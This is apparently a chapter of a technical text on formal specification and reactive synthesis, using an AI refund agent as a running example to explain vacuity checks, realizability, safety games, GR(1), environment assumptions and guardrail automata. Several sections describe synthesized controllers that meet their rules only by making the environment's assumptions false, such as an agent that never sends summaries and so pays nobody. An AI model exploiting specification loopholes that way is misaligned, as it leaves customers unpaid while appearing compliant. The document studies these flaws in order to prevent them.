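Some errors can be found without knowing what the shop intended. A formula that no trace satisfies, or that every trace satisfies, cannot be the right translation of a real rule, and Quansah and Bonnah use Spot to test for both. The test is weak, as the gap between their 86% and 28% shows. A common mistake among the students in *Little Tricky Logic* was to write (G r) U ¬r, where r means that a red light is on. Any trace that starts with the light off satisfies this formula, because U allows ¬r to hold at step 0, so Greenman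 and colleagues are wrong to call it unsatisfiable. The formula is equivalent to ¬r and would pass the check.

A vacuity check detects when a rule holds for an uninteresting reason. The usual method is to replace part of the formula with something stricter and test the system again. Suppose a model checker confirms that the refund agent satisfies ¬p W a. Replacing a with "false" gives ¬p W false, which is equivalent to G ¬p. If the agent satisfies that too, it never pays anyone, so the original result doesn't depend on approvals. In G(q → F m), replacing F m with "false" gives G ¬q, which holds if no request ever arrives in the model under test. An implication whose left side is an assumption about the environment can also hold vacuously, because a controller may be able to make the assumption false.

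Rules can also conflict. Suppose one department requires a payment after every request, G(q → F p), and another forbids all payments, G ¬p. A program that looks for a trace satisfying both will find one with no requests. Adding F q, which requires at least one request, exposes the contradiction. Before using their rules, Xiao and colleagues check them for conflicts and check that each rule has at least one possible implementation and one possible environment.

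Such checks can still miss a conflict that depends on the inputs. For example, "pay within two steps of a request" and "pay only after an approval" conflict only when the manager doesn't answer quickly. To find that conflict, the engineer has to check whether a single controller can follow both rules for all inputs.

### Inclusion in a base safety rule

If the shop already has a trusted formula, a program can test whether a new one is at least as strict by checking that every trace satisfying the new formula also satisfies the trusted one. The long approval formula passes this test when the short one is the trusted formula. The test fails if they are swapped, because the trace {a}, {p}, {p} satisfies the short formula but not the long one.

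Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, build the test into a translator called AutoSafeLTL. A language model turns a navigation task into a formula, and the program checks the formula against a set of base safety rules. If the formula fails, a second model interprets the counterexample and suggests a correction, and this repeats until the formula passes. Li and colleagues report a violation rate of 0%.

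That figure follows largely from the design, since the loop accepts only formulas that pass. It does not measure whether a formula still describes the task. A contradiction passes every inclusion check because no trace satisfies it, and G ¬p, which blocks all refunds, passes the check against ¬p W a.

The result also depends on the base rules, which Li and colleagues assume to be correct. Their traffic example shows the risk. It has the form "if condition C always holds, then at every step the car has driven 1 km straight and arrived", where C restricts only the steps at which the car goes straight or turns right. A parked car does neither, so it satisfies C at every step, but it never arrives and therefore breaks the safety rule.

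Another weakness is the way propositions are matched. Before the inclusion check, a language model replaces each proposition in the new formula with the most similar one in the base rules, such as `go_straight_500m` with `straight_500m`. If it replaced "the manager approves" with "the customer reports an approval", the check would not detect the change in meaning.

### Rules that compare several runs

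Some precise rules have no LTL formula at all. Suppose a customer's file may contain a confidential medical note, and the shop requires that the agent's outputs reveal nothing about it. Let h be true at step 0 if the note exists, and consider three agents that differ only in when they send the manager a summary:

- Agent 1 always sends a summary at step 1.
- Agent 2 never sends one.
- Agent 3 sends one at step 1 if h is true, and otherwise never.

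Agents 1 and 2 ignore the note and so reveal nothing about it. Agent 3 reveals it to anyone who sees whether a summary arrives. But every trace of agent 3 is also a trace of agent 1 or agent 2, so agent 3 satisfies any formula about single traces that both safe agents satisfy.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements *hyperproperties* in 2008. An ordinary property sorts traces into permitted and forbidden ones, while a hyperproperty sorts whole sets of traces. An extension of LTL called HyperLTL can express many of them by naming several traces at once. If q is the only input other than h, and m the only output, the secrecy rule is

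∀π ∀π′. G(q_π ↔ q_π′) → G(m_π ↔ m_π′)

This means any two runs with the same requests must have the same summaries, whatever the files contain. A rule that customers who differ only in nationality must be treated equally has the same structure. A program watching one run cannot detect a violation, but an auditor can run the agent twice on files that differ only in the note and compare the summaries. If the agent is a language model that chooses its words partly at random, two runs may differ for harmless reasons, so the auditor has to compare how often each output occurs over many runs.

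### Rules without an observable proposition

The rule "Do no harm" is easy to write as G ¬harm, but no program can compute `harm` from the agent's messages and tool calls. Xiao and colleagues require each proposition to be a deterministic test of the current action and the recorded session, such as whether a tool argument matches a pattern. Harm to a customer may depend on circumstances outside that record or appear only months later.

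The shop can replace "harm" in the rule with events it can observe, such as payments above a limit or card numbers in an email. It can also use a classifier to flag harmful messages, but then the formula covers only the messages the classifier recognises. A refund agent could satisfy the resulting formula on every trace and still talk a customer out of a valid claim.

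## Checking whether any controller can keep the rule

A set of formulas can mean exactly what the shop intended and still require more than the agent can deliver. Suppose the shop wants the approval rule and also wants every request to lead to a payment:

(¬p W a) ∧ G(q → F p)

The trace {q}, {a}, {p}, followed by empty steps, satisfies both rules, so the pair is *satisfiable*, meaning that at least one trace makes it true. But no agent can keep both rules, because if a customer makes a request and the manager never approves, the first rule forbids a payment forever and the second requires one.

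A specification is *realizable* if some controller satisfies it for every possible sequence of inputs. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) explains that satisfiability is enough for a closed system, which receives no inputs, but an open system needs realizability. Pnueli points out that a solution relying on satisfiability alone works only if the environment fully cooperates.

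### The original results

According to *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011), two early attempts to synthesise programs from temporal logic relied on satisfiability. Pnueli and Rosner instead treated the environment as an adversary. They proved that a program satisfying φ(x, y) exists exactly when the formula (∀x)(∃y) A φ(x, y) is valid over all trees, where x stands for the inputs, y stands for the outputs, and A means "along every path".

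The trees prevent the controller from using future inputs. A tree represents many runs and branches where their inputs differ. Two runs with the same inputs so far share a node, and each node has only one value of y, so the controller must choose the same y in both.

Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, developed the same idea in 1989 for a more general class of systems. The term "realizability" comes from intuitionistic logic, and Lamport recalls that several people had the idea independently at about the same time. In their account, a specification is unrealizable if and only if it constrains the environment. The shop's two rules constrain the environment because, after a request, both can hold only if a manager approves. They also warn that verification can miss unrealizability, so engineers may prove that an abstract design meets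 its requirements and discover only later that nobody can build it.

Abadi and colleagues also asked what changes if the designer knows exactly how the environment will behave. They treat the specification as an infinite game between system and environment, and apply a theorem that the mathematician Donald Martin proved in 1975. The theorem shows that one side has a winning strategy in every game of a very broad class, which includes all games defined by LTL formulas. The known games in which neither side has one are artificial and are constructed using the axiom of choice. If an LTL specification is unrealizable, meaning that no controller can satisfy it in every environment, the environment therefore has a *counterstrategy*, a way of choosing inputs that leads to a violation whatever the controller does, even if the controller was designed with full knowledge of that counterstrategy.

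In the general model of Abadi and colleagues, the system and its environment do not take turns. The system therefore cannot guarantee even that a register eventually equals 1, because an endless stream of environment actions may leave it no chance to act. The goal becomes realizable if only fair runs count, meaning runs in which the system eventually gets to act. LTL synthesis avoids this by giving each side a move at every step. In real software, a customer who sends messages faster than the agent can process them could cause the same problem.

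### Solving a safety game by hand

For a safety rule, an algorithm can check realizability by solving a game on a finite graph. Take the rule "pay within two steps of the request, never before approval":

(¬p W a) ∧ G(q → (p ∨ X p ∨ X X p))

Suppose the request arrives at step 0 and no other request follows. This restriction can only make the agent's task easier, so if the agent cannot keep the rule in this case, it cannot keep it in general.

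Each state of the game records what matters about the past. States 0, 1 and 2 give the number of steps since the request when there has been no earlier approval. In the state "paid", the agent has paid with approval, and in the state "broken", it has violated the rule. At each step, the environment first decides whether an approval arrives, and then the agent decides whether to pay.

| State | Approval arrives, agent pays | No approval, agent pays | No approval, agent waits |
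|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | paid | broken | 1 |
| 1 | paid | broken | 2 |
| 2 | paid | broken | broken |

The agent could also wait after an approval, but the table omits this option because paying at once always keeps the rule.

Let δ(s, i, o) be the state that follows s when the environment chooses input i and the controller chooses output o. For any set of states X, the *controllable predecessor* is

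CPre(X) = {s : for every input i there is an output o with δ(s, i, o) in X}

These are the states from which the controller can ensure that the next state is in X. This definition is for a Mealy controller. For a Moore controller, a single output has to work for every input.

The *winning region* is the set of states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever. To compute it, the algorithm starts with all the safe states and repeatedly removes any state that is not in CPre of the current set. The set can only shrink, so on a finite graph it eventually stops changing. The result is the greatest fixed point of "safe and in CPre(X)", the largest set that this operation leaves unchanged.

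| Round | Removed | Reason | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | broken | it is not safe | 0, 1, 2, paid |
| 1 | 2 | without an approval, both paying and waiting lead to "broken" | 0, 1, paid |
| 2 | 1 | without an approval, paying leads to "broken" and waiting leads to 2 | 0, paid |
| 3 | 0 | without an approval, paying leads to "broken" and waiting leads to 1 | paid |

A fourth round removes nothing. The case starts in state 0, which is outside the winning region, so the rule is unrealizable.

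The table also shows the counterstrategy. In every round, the input that led to the removal was "no approval", so the environment wins by sending the request and never approving it. The round in which a state is removed limits how many steps this takes. State 0 is removed in round 3, so the violation comes within three steps, at step 0, 1 or 2. The agent can only choose between paying without approval and missing the deadline. The environment need not be hostile, since a manager on holiday would produce the same inputs.

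If state 0 had survived, we could have built a controller from the winning region. For each state in the region and each input, at least one output keeps the system in the region. A controller that always picks such an output never breaks the rule. A shield uses the same region to decide which actions to allow.

### What changes for liveness

The original pair of rules has no deadline, so its game needs only one waiting state. If no approval arrives, the agent can remain in that state by waiting. The safety computation therefore never removes the state, although an agent that waits there forever violates G(q → F p).

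To check whether the controller can reach a goal, the algorithm starts with the goal states, here just "paid", and repeatedly adds every state from which the controller can force the next state into the current set. The result is a least fixed point. The waiting state is never added, because without an approval the agent can only stay there or break the approval rule. The environment's counterstrategy is still to withhold approval, but now it has to do so forever, and there is no step at which the agent has definitely failed.

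Some goals must be met again and again, such as having no unpaid requests infinitely often. The algorithm then nests the two computations. The inner least fixed point finds the states from which the controller can force the next visit to the goal, and the outer greatest fixed point keeps only those from which it can repeat this forever. In symbols, with Z for the outer set and Y for the inner one, the winning region is

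νZ. μY. (goal ∩ CPre(Z)) ∪ CPre(Y)

where ν marks a greatest fixed point and μ a least one.

Conflicts that involve liveness are also harder for people to spot. Chatterjee and colleagues wrote several unrealizable specifications while working on hardware designs. One was especially hard to analyse, and they simplify it to two rules. Every request must receive a grant at some later step, and no grant may come immediately after a cancel signal or another grant. If the environment sends a request and signals cancel at that step and every later one, the system can never grant the request. Each rule is reasonable alone, and no finite trace shows that the second stops the system from satisfying the first.

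### The cost of the check

Realizability for LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case any algorithm needs time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Ignoring constants, a formula of length 10 could require 2^(2^10) steps, a number with 309 digits.

The two exponentials come from two steps in Pnueli and Rosner's method. The first step turns the formula into a Büchi automaton, a machine that accepts or rejects infinite traces, and this automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. It may also be nondeterministic, which means it can guess how the trace will continue and accept if any guess is right. A controller has to act before the rest of the trace is available, so the second step builds a deterministic automaton that tracks all the guesses at once. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the first.

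Realizability is harder to check than consistency, even without the translation from LTL. When the specification consists of a finite-state machine and a Büchi automaton, checking whether at least one infinite behaviour satisfies it takes polynomial time, but the realizability algorithm of Abadi and colleagues takes exponential time.

These results led many engineers to dismiss synthesis as impractical. Bloem and colleagues showed that a restricted form of LTL, called generalized reactivity of rank 1 or GR(1), avoids most of the cost. Its central part is

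(G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₘ) → (G F q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F qₙ)

Here each pᵢ and qⱼ stands for a condition on a single step, not for one of the refund agent's propositions. If the environment meets each of its m conditions infinitely often, the controller must meet each of its n conditions infinitely often. Both sides can also have initial conditions and safety rules that relate one step to the next.

Many ordinary requirements can be written in this form, sometimes by adding a variable. In a lift controller that Bloem and colleagues specify, a call button stays lit until the lift reaches that floor, so "every call is eventually answered" becomes G F(not lit or lift at the floor). The refund agent's requests last only one step, so the engineer would add a bit called `owed`, which turns on at an unpaid request and off at the next payment. G(q → F p) becomes G F ¬owed.

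The solution uses three nested fixed points. The outermost keeps the controller cycling through its n goals, the middle one ensures progress towards the next goal, and the innermost finds states where the controller can instead prevent one of the environment's m conditions from ever holding again. A direct implementation takes a number of steps cubic in the size of the state space Σ, where each step operates on a whole set of states at once. Reusing intermediate results reduces this to O(nm|Σ|²) steps.

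GR(1) avoids the double exponential because the engineer writes rules that already correspond to deterministic automata, so the algorithm doesn't have to translate or determinise them. The algorithm is quadratic in the number of states, but that number doubles with each additional proposition, so twenty propositions give about a million states. GR(1) also can't express some LTL requirements, such as a guarantee, for several pairs of events, that if the first event in a pair happens infinitely often, so does the second. Bloem and colleagues still used it to synthesise a buffer from IBM and an arbiter for a standard bus, which they describe as the first realistic industrial examples after earlier work on toy problems.

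### What current solvers can handle

Worst-case complexity is a poor guide to performance on typical specifications. The annual reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, tests solvers on a shared collection of problems. Its 2025 LTL track had 1,586 specifications, and solvers had 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory for each. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 (82%), and SemML, which uses machine learning to guide its search, solved 1,295. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025) report that SemML's first version won the competition's LTL realizability tracks after another solver, Strix, had dominated for years. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes a new version that solves significantly more of the competition's problems than Strix, ltlsynt or the first version, and is much faster.

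A general-purpose language model has since beaten the 2025 winner on the same collection. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) describes a loop in which a model reads the specification and writes a circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language. If the specification is unrealizable, the model instead writes a counterstrategy, a circuit that plays the environment's part. A model checker then either proves the circuit correct or returns a trace that shows the error, in which case the model tries again. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 problems (640 realizable and 752 unrealizable) at the first attempt and 1,467, or 92%, after two rounds of corrections. With its reasoning turned off, it solved 123.

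These answers are as trustworthy as a conventional solver's, because the model checker verifies each one. But a language model that finds no correct circuit leaves the question open, whereas a conventional solver will settle any LTL specification given enough time and memory.

The refund agent's rules are tiny in comparison with a benchmark such as the completion detector in *Natural Synthesis*, which has 27 input signals. An engineer can check the original pair with one command:

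`ltlsynt --ins=q,a --outs=p -f '(!p W a) & G(q -> F p)' --realizability`

With the last option, Spot's tool prints only REALIZABLE or UNREALIZABLE and does not construct a controller.

Rules about amounts of money need more than true-or-false propositions. Di Stefano (2026) presents sweap, a tool that synthesises systems whose specifications involve integers. It replaces the integer problem with a finite approximation, gives this to an ordinary solver, and refines the approximation when the solver's answer does not hold for the original problem.

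### Explaining an unrealizable specification

An engineer who gets the result UNREALIZABLE still has to find which rules conflict before repairing the specification. A simple way is to delete the rules one at a time, putting a rule back only if the specification becomes realizable without it. The rules that remain form a minimal conflict. In the shop's pair, both rules remain because each is realizable on its own.

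A counterstrategy shows how the conflict arises. It has the same form as a controller, but it reads the agent's outputs and produces the environment's inputs. Some tools present it as a game in which the engineer chooses the outputs and always loses. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, note that counterstrategies for larger systems can be hard to understand.

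A counterstrategy may also include details that are irrelevant to the conflict. Alur and colleagues analyse a version of the hardware example in which the system must also issue valid grants infinitely often, but no grant is valid while the cancel signal is on. No controller can meet this requirement if cancel stays on forever, whatever the request signal does. The first counterstrategy from the tool RATSY kept both signals on forever. When the researchers excluded it by assuming that the request signal would be off infinitely often, RATSY returned another in which requests varied but cancel stayed on.

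Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for shorter explanations of why a shield cannot exist. Their specifications compare numbers, so a state can have infinitely many successors. In one example the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the controller chooses an integer y, under two rules:

- If x < 2, then y must be greater than 1 at the next step.
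- If x ≥ 2, then y must be less than x at the same step.

The environment wins by choosing x = 1 and then x = 2. At the second step y must be greater than 1 and less than 2, which no integer satisfies. Rodríguez and colleagues call this explanation *unconditional*, because the environment can fix its moves in advance. The case of the manager who never approves is also unconditional. In a *conditional* explanation, the environment's moves depend on what the controller has done. The earlier rule G(refund ↔ X approve) has only conditional explanations, because the manager must see whether the agent paid before doing the opposite.

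To find an explanation, the program writes out the specification for a fixed number of steps and uses a logic solver to check whether the environment can force a violation within them. If not, it adds a step and tries again. Any explanation it finds proves that the specification is unrealizable. If a search for unconditional explanations fails, the specification may still be unrealizable, because it may have only conditional explanations. For an unrealizable safety specification, a search that allows conditional explanations will find one once it covers enough steps.

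The two kinds of explanation can reveal different faults in a specification. Rodríguez and colleagues describe a drone that must avoid obstacles in wind. An unconditional explanation showed that the specification allowed wind so strong that the drone would crash whatever it did. In a conditional explanation, the drone recovered from a first gust, but a stronger gust from the opposite direction then pushed it into an obstacle. This showed that the specification unrealistically let the wind reverse between one step and the next.

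Conditional explanations take much longer to find. On modified industrial benchmarks, the faster of the two methods searched 100 steps for an unconditional explanation in 8 to 14 seconds, after a few seconds of preparation. A conditional search over only 10 steps took 6 to 89 minutes, and at 20 steps it gave no result for half of the benchmark versions. An engineer would therefore start with the unconditional search, which may be enough for a simple conflict such as a missing approval.

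### Repairing the specification

The shop can weaken one of its rules by replacing G(q → F p) with G(a → F p). The agent then has to pay only after an approval, and it can satisfy both rules by paying as soon as the approval arrives. It can even meet a two-step deadline if the deadline runs from the approval rather than the request. The weaker rule doesn't guarantee payment to customers whose requests are never answered.

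Another repair is to give the agent a new output. Suppose the agent may issue store credit (proposition c) without approval, and the second rule becomes G(q → F(p ∨ c)). The agent can now answer every request, with credit if necessary.

In other cases the agent needs to observe more, or sooner. For example, a Mealy agent can keep G(p ↔ a), but a Moore agent cannot. The engineer also has to check whether the rule depends on facts the agent never sees. If the shop requires the agent to pay every approved refund except those to frozen accounts, the agent cannot comply unless it can see the account status. A standard solver assumes the controller can see every input, so it will not detect this problem if the status is listed as an input.

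Finally, the shop can keep both original rules and assume that managers will eventually approve every request. If that assumption holds, the agent can pay every customer without breaking the approval rule.

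## Adding assumptions about the environment

Written in LTL, the *assumption* that managers will eventually approve every request is

G(q → F a)

The specification then becomes the implication A → G, where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. In this case the guarantee is the shop's two rules, (¬p W a) ∧ G(q → F p). G in front of a formula still means "always".

This specification is realizable. An agent can satisfy it by paying whenever an approval arrives and at no other time.

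### What the implication promises

An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. A controller that satisfies A → G therefore ensures only that G holds on every trace where A holds. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, point out that standard synthesis treats the other three combinations of truth values as equally good. It ranks a trace on which the customer gets the money no higher than one on which the assumption fails and the customer gets nothing.

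The assumption also applies to the whole trace. If the manager answers ninety-nine requests and ignores the hundredth, A is false and the implication is true, whatever happened to the other ninety-nine customers. Neither side has a deadline, so even a year's wait doesn't prove that either has broken a rule.

The approval rule is more secure. After any finite prefix, the manager can still make G(q → F a) true by answering every request from then on. If the agent had already paid without approval, the resulting trace would satisfy A and break the guarantee. Any controller that satisfies A → G must therefore follow the approval rule on every trace, even one on which the manager never answers. This argument requires that the manager can always make A true, which may not hold for a different assumption.

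### Finding a missing assumption

An assumption can be too strong or too weak to be useful. Chatterjee and colleagues show this with their hardware example, in which the environment wins by keeping the cancel signal on. They consider several assumptions that might prevent this.

| Assumption | Effect |
|---|---|
| G ¬cancel | sufficient, but it forbids the signal altogether, so the system could simply ignore it |
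| G F ¬cancel | sufficient, but the signal must keep going off even if nobody sends a request |
| G(req → F ¬cancel) | too weak |
| G(req → X F ¬cancel) | sufficient |
| G(req → X F(¬cancel ∨ grant)) | sufficient, and the signal need not go off once the system has answered the request |

The third assumption fails because of a single step. The environment can satisfy it by sending a request while cancel is off, then turn cancel on permanently at the next step. If the system grants at that next step, the environment instead keeps cancel off, sends another request, and turns cancel on permanently one step later. The grant rules out another grant one step later, and the cancel signal rules out all later grants. Infinitely many sufficient assumptions lie between the third and the fourth, and Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that "weakest" and "desirable" are hard to define.

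The refund assumption, G(q → F a), is also stronger than necessary. Under ¬p W a, the first approval in a case unlocks every later payment, so the agent needs to assume only F q → F a, meaning that if anyone ever makes a request, at least one approval arrives. A manager who approves the first request and ignores the second violates G(q → F a), although the agent could still pay both.

Chatterjee and colleagues also give an algorithm that computes assumptions from the game graph in two steps. The first step deletes as few of the environment's moves as possible, which gives a safety assumption. In the earlier game with a two-step deadline, deleting the move "no approval" in state 2 is enough, because the manager must then answer by that point. The smallest deletion is not always unique. Deleting the same move in state 0 or state 1 instead would also work, but would give the manager less time.

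The second step adds fairness conditions to some of the remaining moves. A fairness condition requires the environment to make a move infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances to do so. In the version without a deadline, one fairness condition on "approve" in the waiting state is enough. Finding the smallest set of fair moves is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. For the simpler kinds of liveness goal, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a set from which no condition can be dropped.

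Alur and colleagues object that this algorithm outputs an automaton, which may have no equivalent LTL formula and can be hard to understand. Their own method produces short formulas. It searches for simple formulas that hold on every run of a counterstrategy, using only variables that the engineer selects. The negation of any such formula is a candidate assumption, because an environment that satisfies it can no longer follow the counterstrategy. If the specification is still unrealizable, the program computes a new counterstrategy and repeats the search. The engineer limits the depth of the search, so it can miss an assumption that would have worked.

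On every run of the refund counterstrategy, approvals eventually stop for good (F G ¬a). Assuming the negation, G F a, makes the shop's rules realizable, but it requires managers to keep approving things forever, even if no customer asks. G F ¬cancel has the same flaw. The engineer has to notice such flaws, because the method establishes only what the controller needs, not whether real managers behave that way.

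In the thesis *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Nayak (2026) argues that existing methods often restrict the environment too much. Nayak's method computes assumptions that allow every behaviour in which the other components cooperate enough for the controller to succeed. For systems with several components, it repeats the computation until each component has a contract that specifies what it may assume and what it must guarantee. Engineers can then build the components separately. Nayak applies the approach to robots that work with people and ask for help only when they need it.

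Engineers also write assumptions that the controller does not need. *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability* describes a program that drops assumptions until it cannot drop another without making the specification unrealizable. Unnecessary assumptions were very common in benchmarks from the literature. Removing them almost always reduced the total synthesis time, and the resulting controllers kept their guarantees in more environments. However, the program keeps or drops each assumption whole, so it would not weaken G(q → F a) to F q → F a.

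### Controllers that defeat the assumption

Suppose that managers never approve a case until they have seen a summary of it. The engineer adds this fact to the assumption, which becomes

A = G(q → F a) ∧ (¬a W m)

An agent that never sends a summary and never pays now satisfies A → G. If nobody makes a request, it has no obligations. Once somebody does, the first half of A requires an approval, but the second half forbids one because the agent never sends a summary. A is therefore false, which makes the implication true.

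A → G no longer enforces the approval rule either. An agent that never sends a summary and pays every request immediately, without approval, satisfies the formula. The earlier argument fails here because the manager cannot make A true after the first request.

Adding G(q → F m) to the guarantee does not help, although the same formula fixed a similar problem when the agent had to satisfy it unconditionally. Here the implication is true whenever A is false, even if the agent violates the guarantee. The engineer would have to put the formula outside the implication, as in (A → G) ∧ G(q → F m). Dropping ¬a W m from the assumption does not help either. The remaining assumption, G(q → F a), is satisfied by managers who approve without a summary. An agent designed for such managers could wait forever for an approval from the real ones, who do not approve without one.

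A better repair is to correct the assumption. Managers respond to summaries rather than requests, so the assumption should be G(m → F a) ∧ (¬a W m). A manager can satisfy this whatever the agent does. If the agent never sends a summary, the assumption holds as long as nobody approves, and the agent must still pay the customer.

The same trap appears in much smaller specifications. Bloem and colleagues give this one, where r is a request and g is a grant:

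(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

Suppose a specification assumes that requests keep coming, but that after each request no other arrives until there has been a grant. In return, it guarantees a grant one step after every request. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after the first request the environment must wait forever for a grant and so cannot keep sending requests, as the assumption requires. This has been compared to a football coach who promises to win provided that no player gets injured, and then injures one of the team's own players.

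Synthesis tools do produce such controllers. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) uses a maze with two rows of three cells, where walls block movement between the rows except in the middle column. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The specification assumes that a second robot keeps visiting the other two corners, since otherwise that robot could park in the middle column and make the task impossible.

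The robots could take turns, but slugs, a widely used tool for GR(1) synthesis, produced a different strategy. If the second robot goes through to the upper row, the controlled robot moves into the lower left corner and stays there, so the second robot can never return to that corner. If the second robot hesitates at the start, the controlled robot parks in the middle column instead. In both cases the controlled robot abandons its own task, but the strategy is still formally correct because the assumption is false.

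### A stricter reading of the implication

Algorithms for GR(1) usually use a stricter form of the implication, in which the system must satisfy its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment satisfies its safety assumptions. This excludes the system that never grants anything, because G(r → X g) is a safety property and the system violates it while the environment still satisfies every safety assumption.

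Bloem and colleagues then weaken the guarantee to G(r → F g), which requires a grant eventually, but not necessarily at the next step. The system can once again refuse every grant, because refusing never breaks a safety rule. For the refund agent, the strict reading rules out payment without approval but still allows an agent that sends no summaries and pays nobody. The strict reading makes no difference in the maze, where both robots' tasks are liveness goals.

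### Assumptions as strategies of the environment

An engineer can also test the assumption A itself by checking whether the environment could satisfy it whatever the system did. Chatterjee and colleagues impose this condition on the assumptions they compute. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) make it part of the definition in *Synthesis under Assumptions*, where an assumption is a non-empty set of environment strategies and the agent has to achieve its goal against each of them. An LTL formula stands for the set of environment strategies that make it true against every possible agent.

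No agent can falsify the assumption when it faces one of these strategies, and Aminof and colleagues write that their definition completely avoids the problem. The definition rules out the assumption in the request and grant example, since no environment can keep sending requests to a system that never grants any. But it also rules out the assumption in the maze, because a robot in the middle column can always block the other one, even though that assumption was reasonable for a robot that nobody obstructs.

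The faulty refund assumption, A = G(q → F a) ∧ (¬a W m), meets the definition. The environment consists of the customers and the manager, who together can satisfy A if the customers make no request until the agent has sent a summary. With such customers, an agent that never sends a summary never receives a request, so it achieves its goal by doing nothing.

Aminof and colleagues prove that a specification has a solution under their definition exactly when some agent strategy satisfies the implication, so an engineer can still use an ordinary synthesis tool. Every strategy that satisfies the implication also counts under their definition, including those that make A false. But some other strategies count too, because the implication lets the environment choose its behaviour knowing the agent's strategy, and their definition does not.

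The refund assumption passes the test only because customers and managers count as one player. *LTL Synthesis under Multi-Agent Environment Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) separates the players. Its environment consists of several agents and a shared world, each with its own formula. The world must be able to satisfy its formula whatever the agents do, and each agent must be able to satisfy its own formula whatever the other agents do, provided the world behaves as assumed. If the shop assigns A to the manager, who controls only a, the assumption fails this test. If a customer makes a request and the refund agent sends nothing, the manager cannot satisfy both halves of A. The corrected assumption, G(m → F a) ∧ (¬a W m), passes. Separating the players does not change the worst-case complexity, which remains 2EXPTIME-complete.

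*Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) allows assumptions about other agents' assumptions. The refund agent might assume that a manager will answer, and that the manager is relying on the agent to send summaries. Two agents may also hold contradictory assumptions about a third. The method does not require access to the agents' internal strategies, so it can cover agents based on machine learning.

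The method builds a *guardrail automaton* from an agent's formula and assumptions. The automaton reads the record of a run and reports when no permitted strategy of that agent could have produced it. The first report identifies the agent's latest move as the cause, so the shop can tell whether the manager or the refund agent broke its specification. An agent whose formula is only F p will never trigger a report by failing to make p true, because p could still become true at the next step.

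### Leaving the environment a way to comply

Majumdar and colleagues keep the implication and add a condition on the system's strategy, which they call *non-conflictingness*. Every finite run that follows the strategy must have an infinite continuation that also follows it and satisfies the environment's liveness assumptions. In the maze, a strategy that parks the robot in the lower left corner violates this condition, because the other robot can never reach that corner again. Taking turns satisfies it, and both robots then complete their tasks if the other robot reaches its corners whenever it can.

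No LTL formula can express this condition, because LTL formulas describe single traces and this is a *branching* property. It depends on the other ways a run could continue, so removing some of a system's possible traces can make a non-conflicting system conflicting. Majumdar and colleagues therefore changed the usual GR(1) algorithm to nest four fixed points instead of three, but its running time still grows with the square of the number of states.

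Non-conflictingness rules out a refund agent that never sends a summary, because after a request no continuation could satisfy A. However, it requires only that some continuation satisfying A exists, however unlikely. An agent could send the manager a summary only after the customer's fiftieth request, and pay once an approval arrives. This agent is non-conflicting because the customer could always go on to reach fifty requests. A customer who asks only once gets nothing, but A is false on that trace, so the agent still satisfies A → G.

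Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, ask for as much cooperation as the specification allows. They distinguish 14 levels, according to whether the system can guarantee A, G or A → G on every trace, or can only keep them possible at every point. Their example is a contract with a computer repair firm. Whenever a customer's computer breaks, the firm must eventually either deliver a new one or deliver free printing supplies at a moment when the old one works again. The contract assumes that traffic jams eventually clear, although the firm can block the road itself, and that a technician who can reach the computer will eventually fix it.

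| What the firm does | What it achieves |
|---|---|
| blocks the road and does nothing else | A → G |
| blocks the road but keeps delivering supplies | A → G, and G always remains possible |
| sends a technician with supplies, road open | A → G, and A always remains possible |
| keeps delivering new computers, road blocked | G |
| keeps delivering new computers, road open | G, and A always remains possible |

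The firm in the second row gets credit because a broken computer might start working again by itself, so "possible" is again a generous standard. The third and fourth rows are incomparable, since one gives priority to the assumption and the other to the guarantee, and the engineer has to decide which matters more. Given this ranking, the algorithm builds a controller that always achieves the highest level it can, and moves up if the environment is more helpful than it had to be. In the worst case this takes doubly exponential time, like ordinary LTL synthesis, although the automata are larger in practice.

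### When an assumption fails in operation

The environment may break the assumptions even if the controller never undermines them. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system designed on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If a 101st plane appears, A → G no longer guarantees anything. The system may stop serving planes altogether, although it could have ignored the extra one or served them all a little more slowly. An algorithm that minimises the controller's size may well use this freedom.

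In the refund example, a manager might approve a case before seeing any summary, which makes ¬a W m permanently false. The agent can then ignore every later request and still satisfy A → G, even though it already has the approval it needs to pay them.

If the guarantee is realizable without the assumption, the engineer can delete the assumption. Otherwise, some violations of it may still be harmless. Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu synthesize *k-resilient* controllers, which keep their guarantees through up to k violations of the safety assumptions, provided that the controller then has enough time without violations to recover. Making a controller tolerate failures of one assumption may make it less tolerant of failures of another, so their method shows the engineer the best available trade-offs.

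*Recovery transitions* are a simpler addition to a finished controller. They define how it reacts to an input that the assumptions forbid, whenever some reaction would still let it satisfy its guarantees if the environment returns to behaving as assumed. In the early approval example, a recovery transition could record the approval and let the agent carry on. But the controller's normal behaviour doesn't change, so it does not prepare for failures as a k-resilient controller does.

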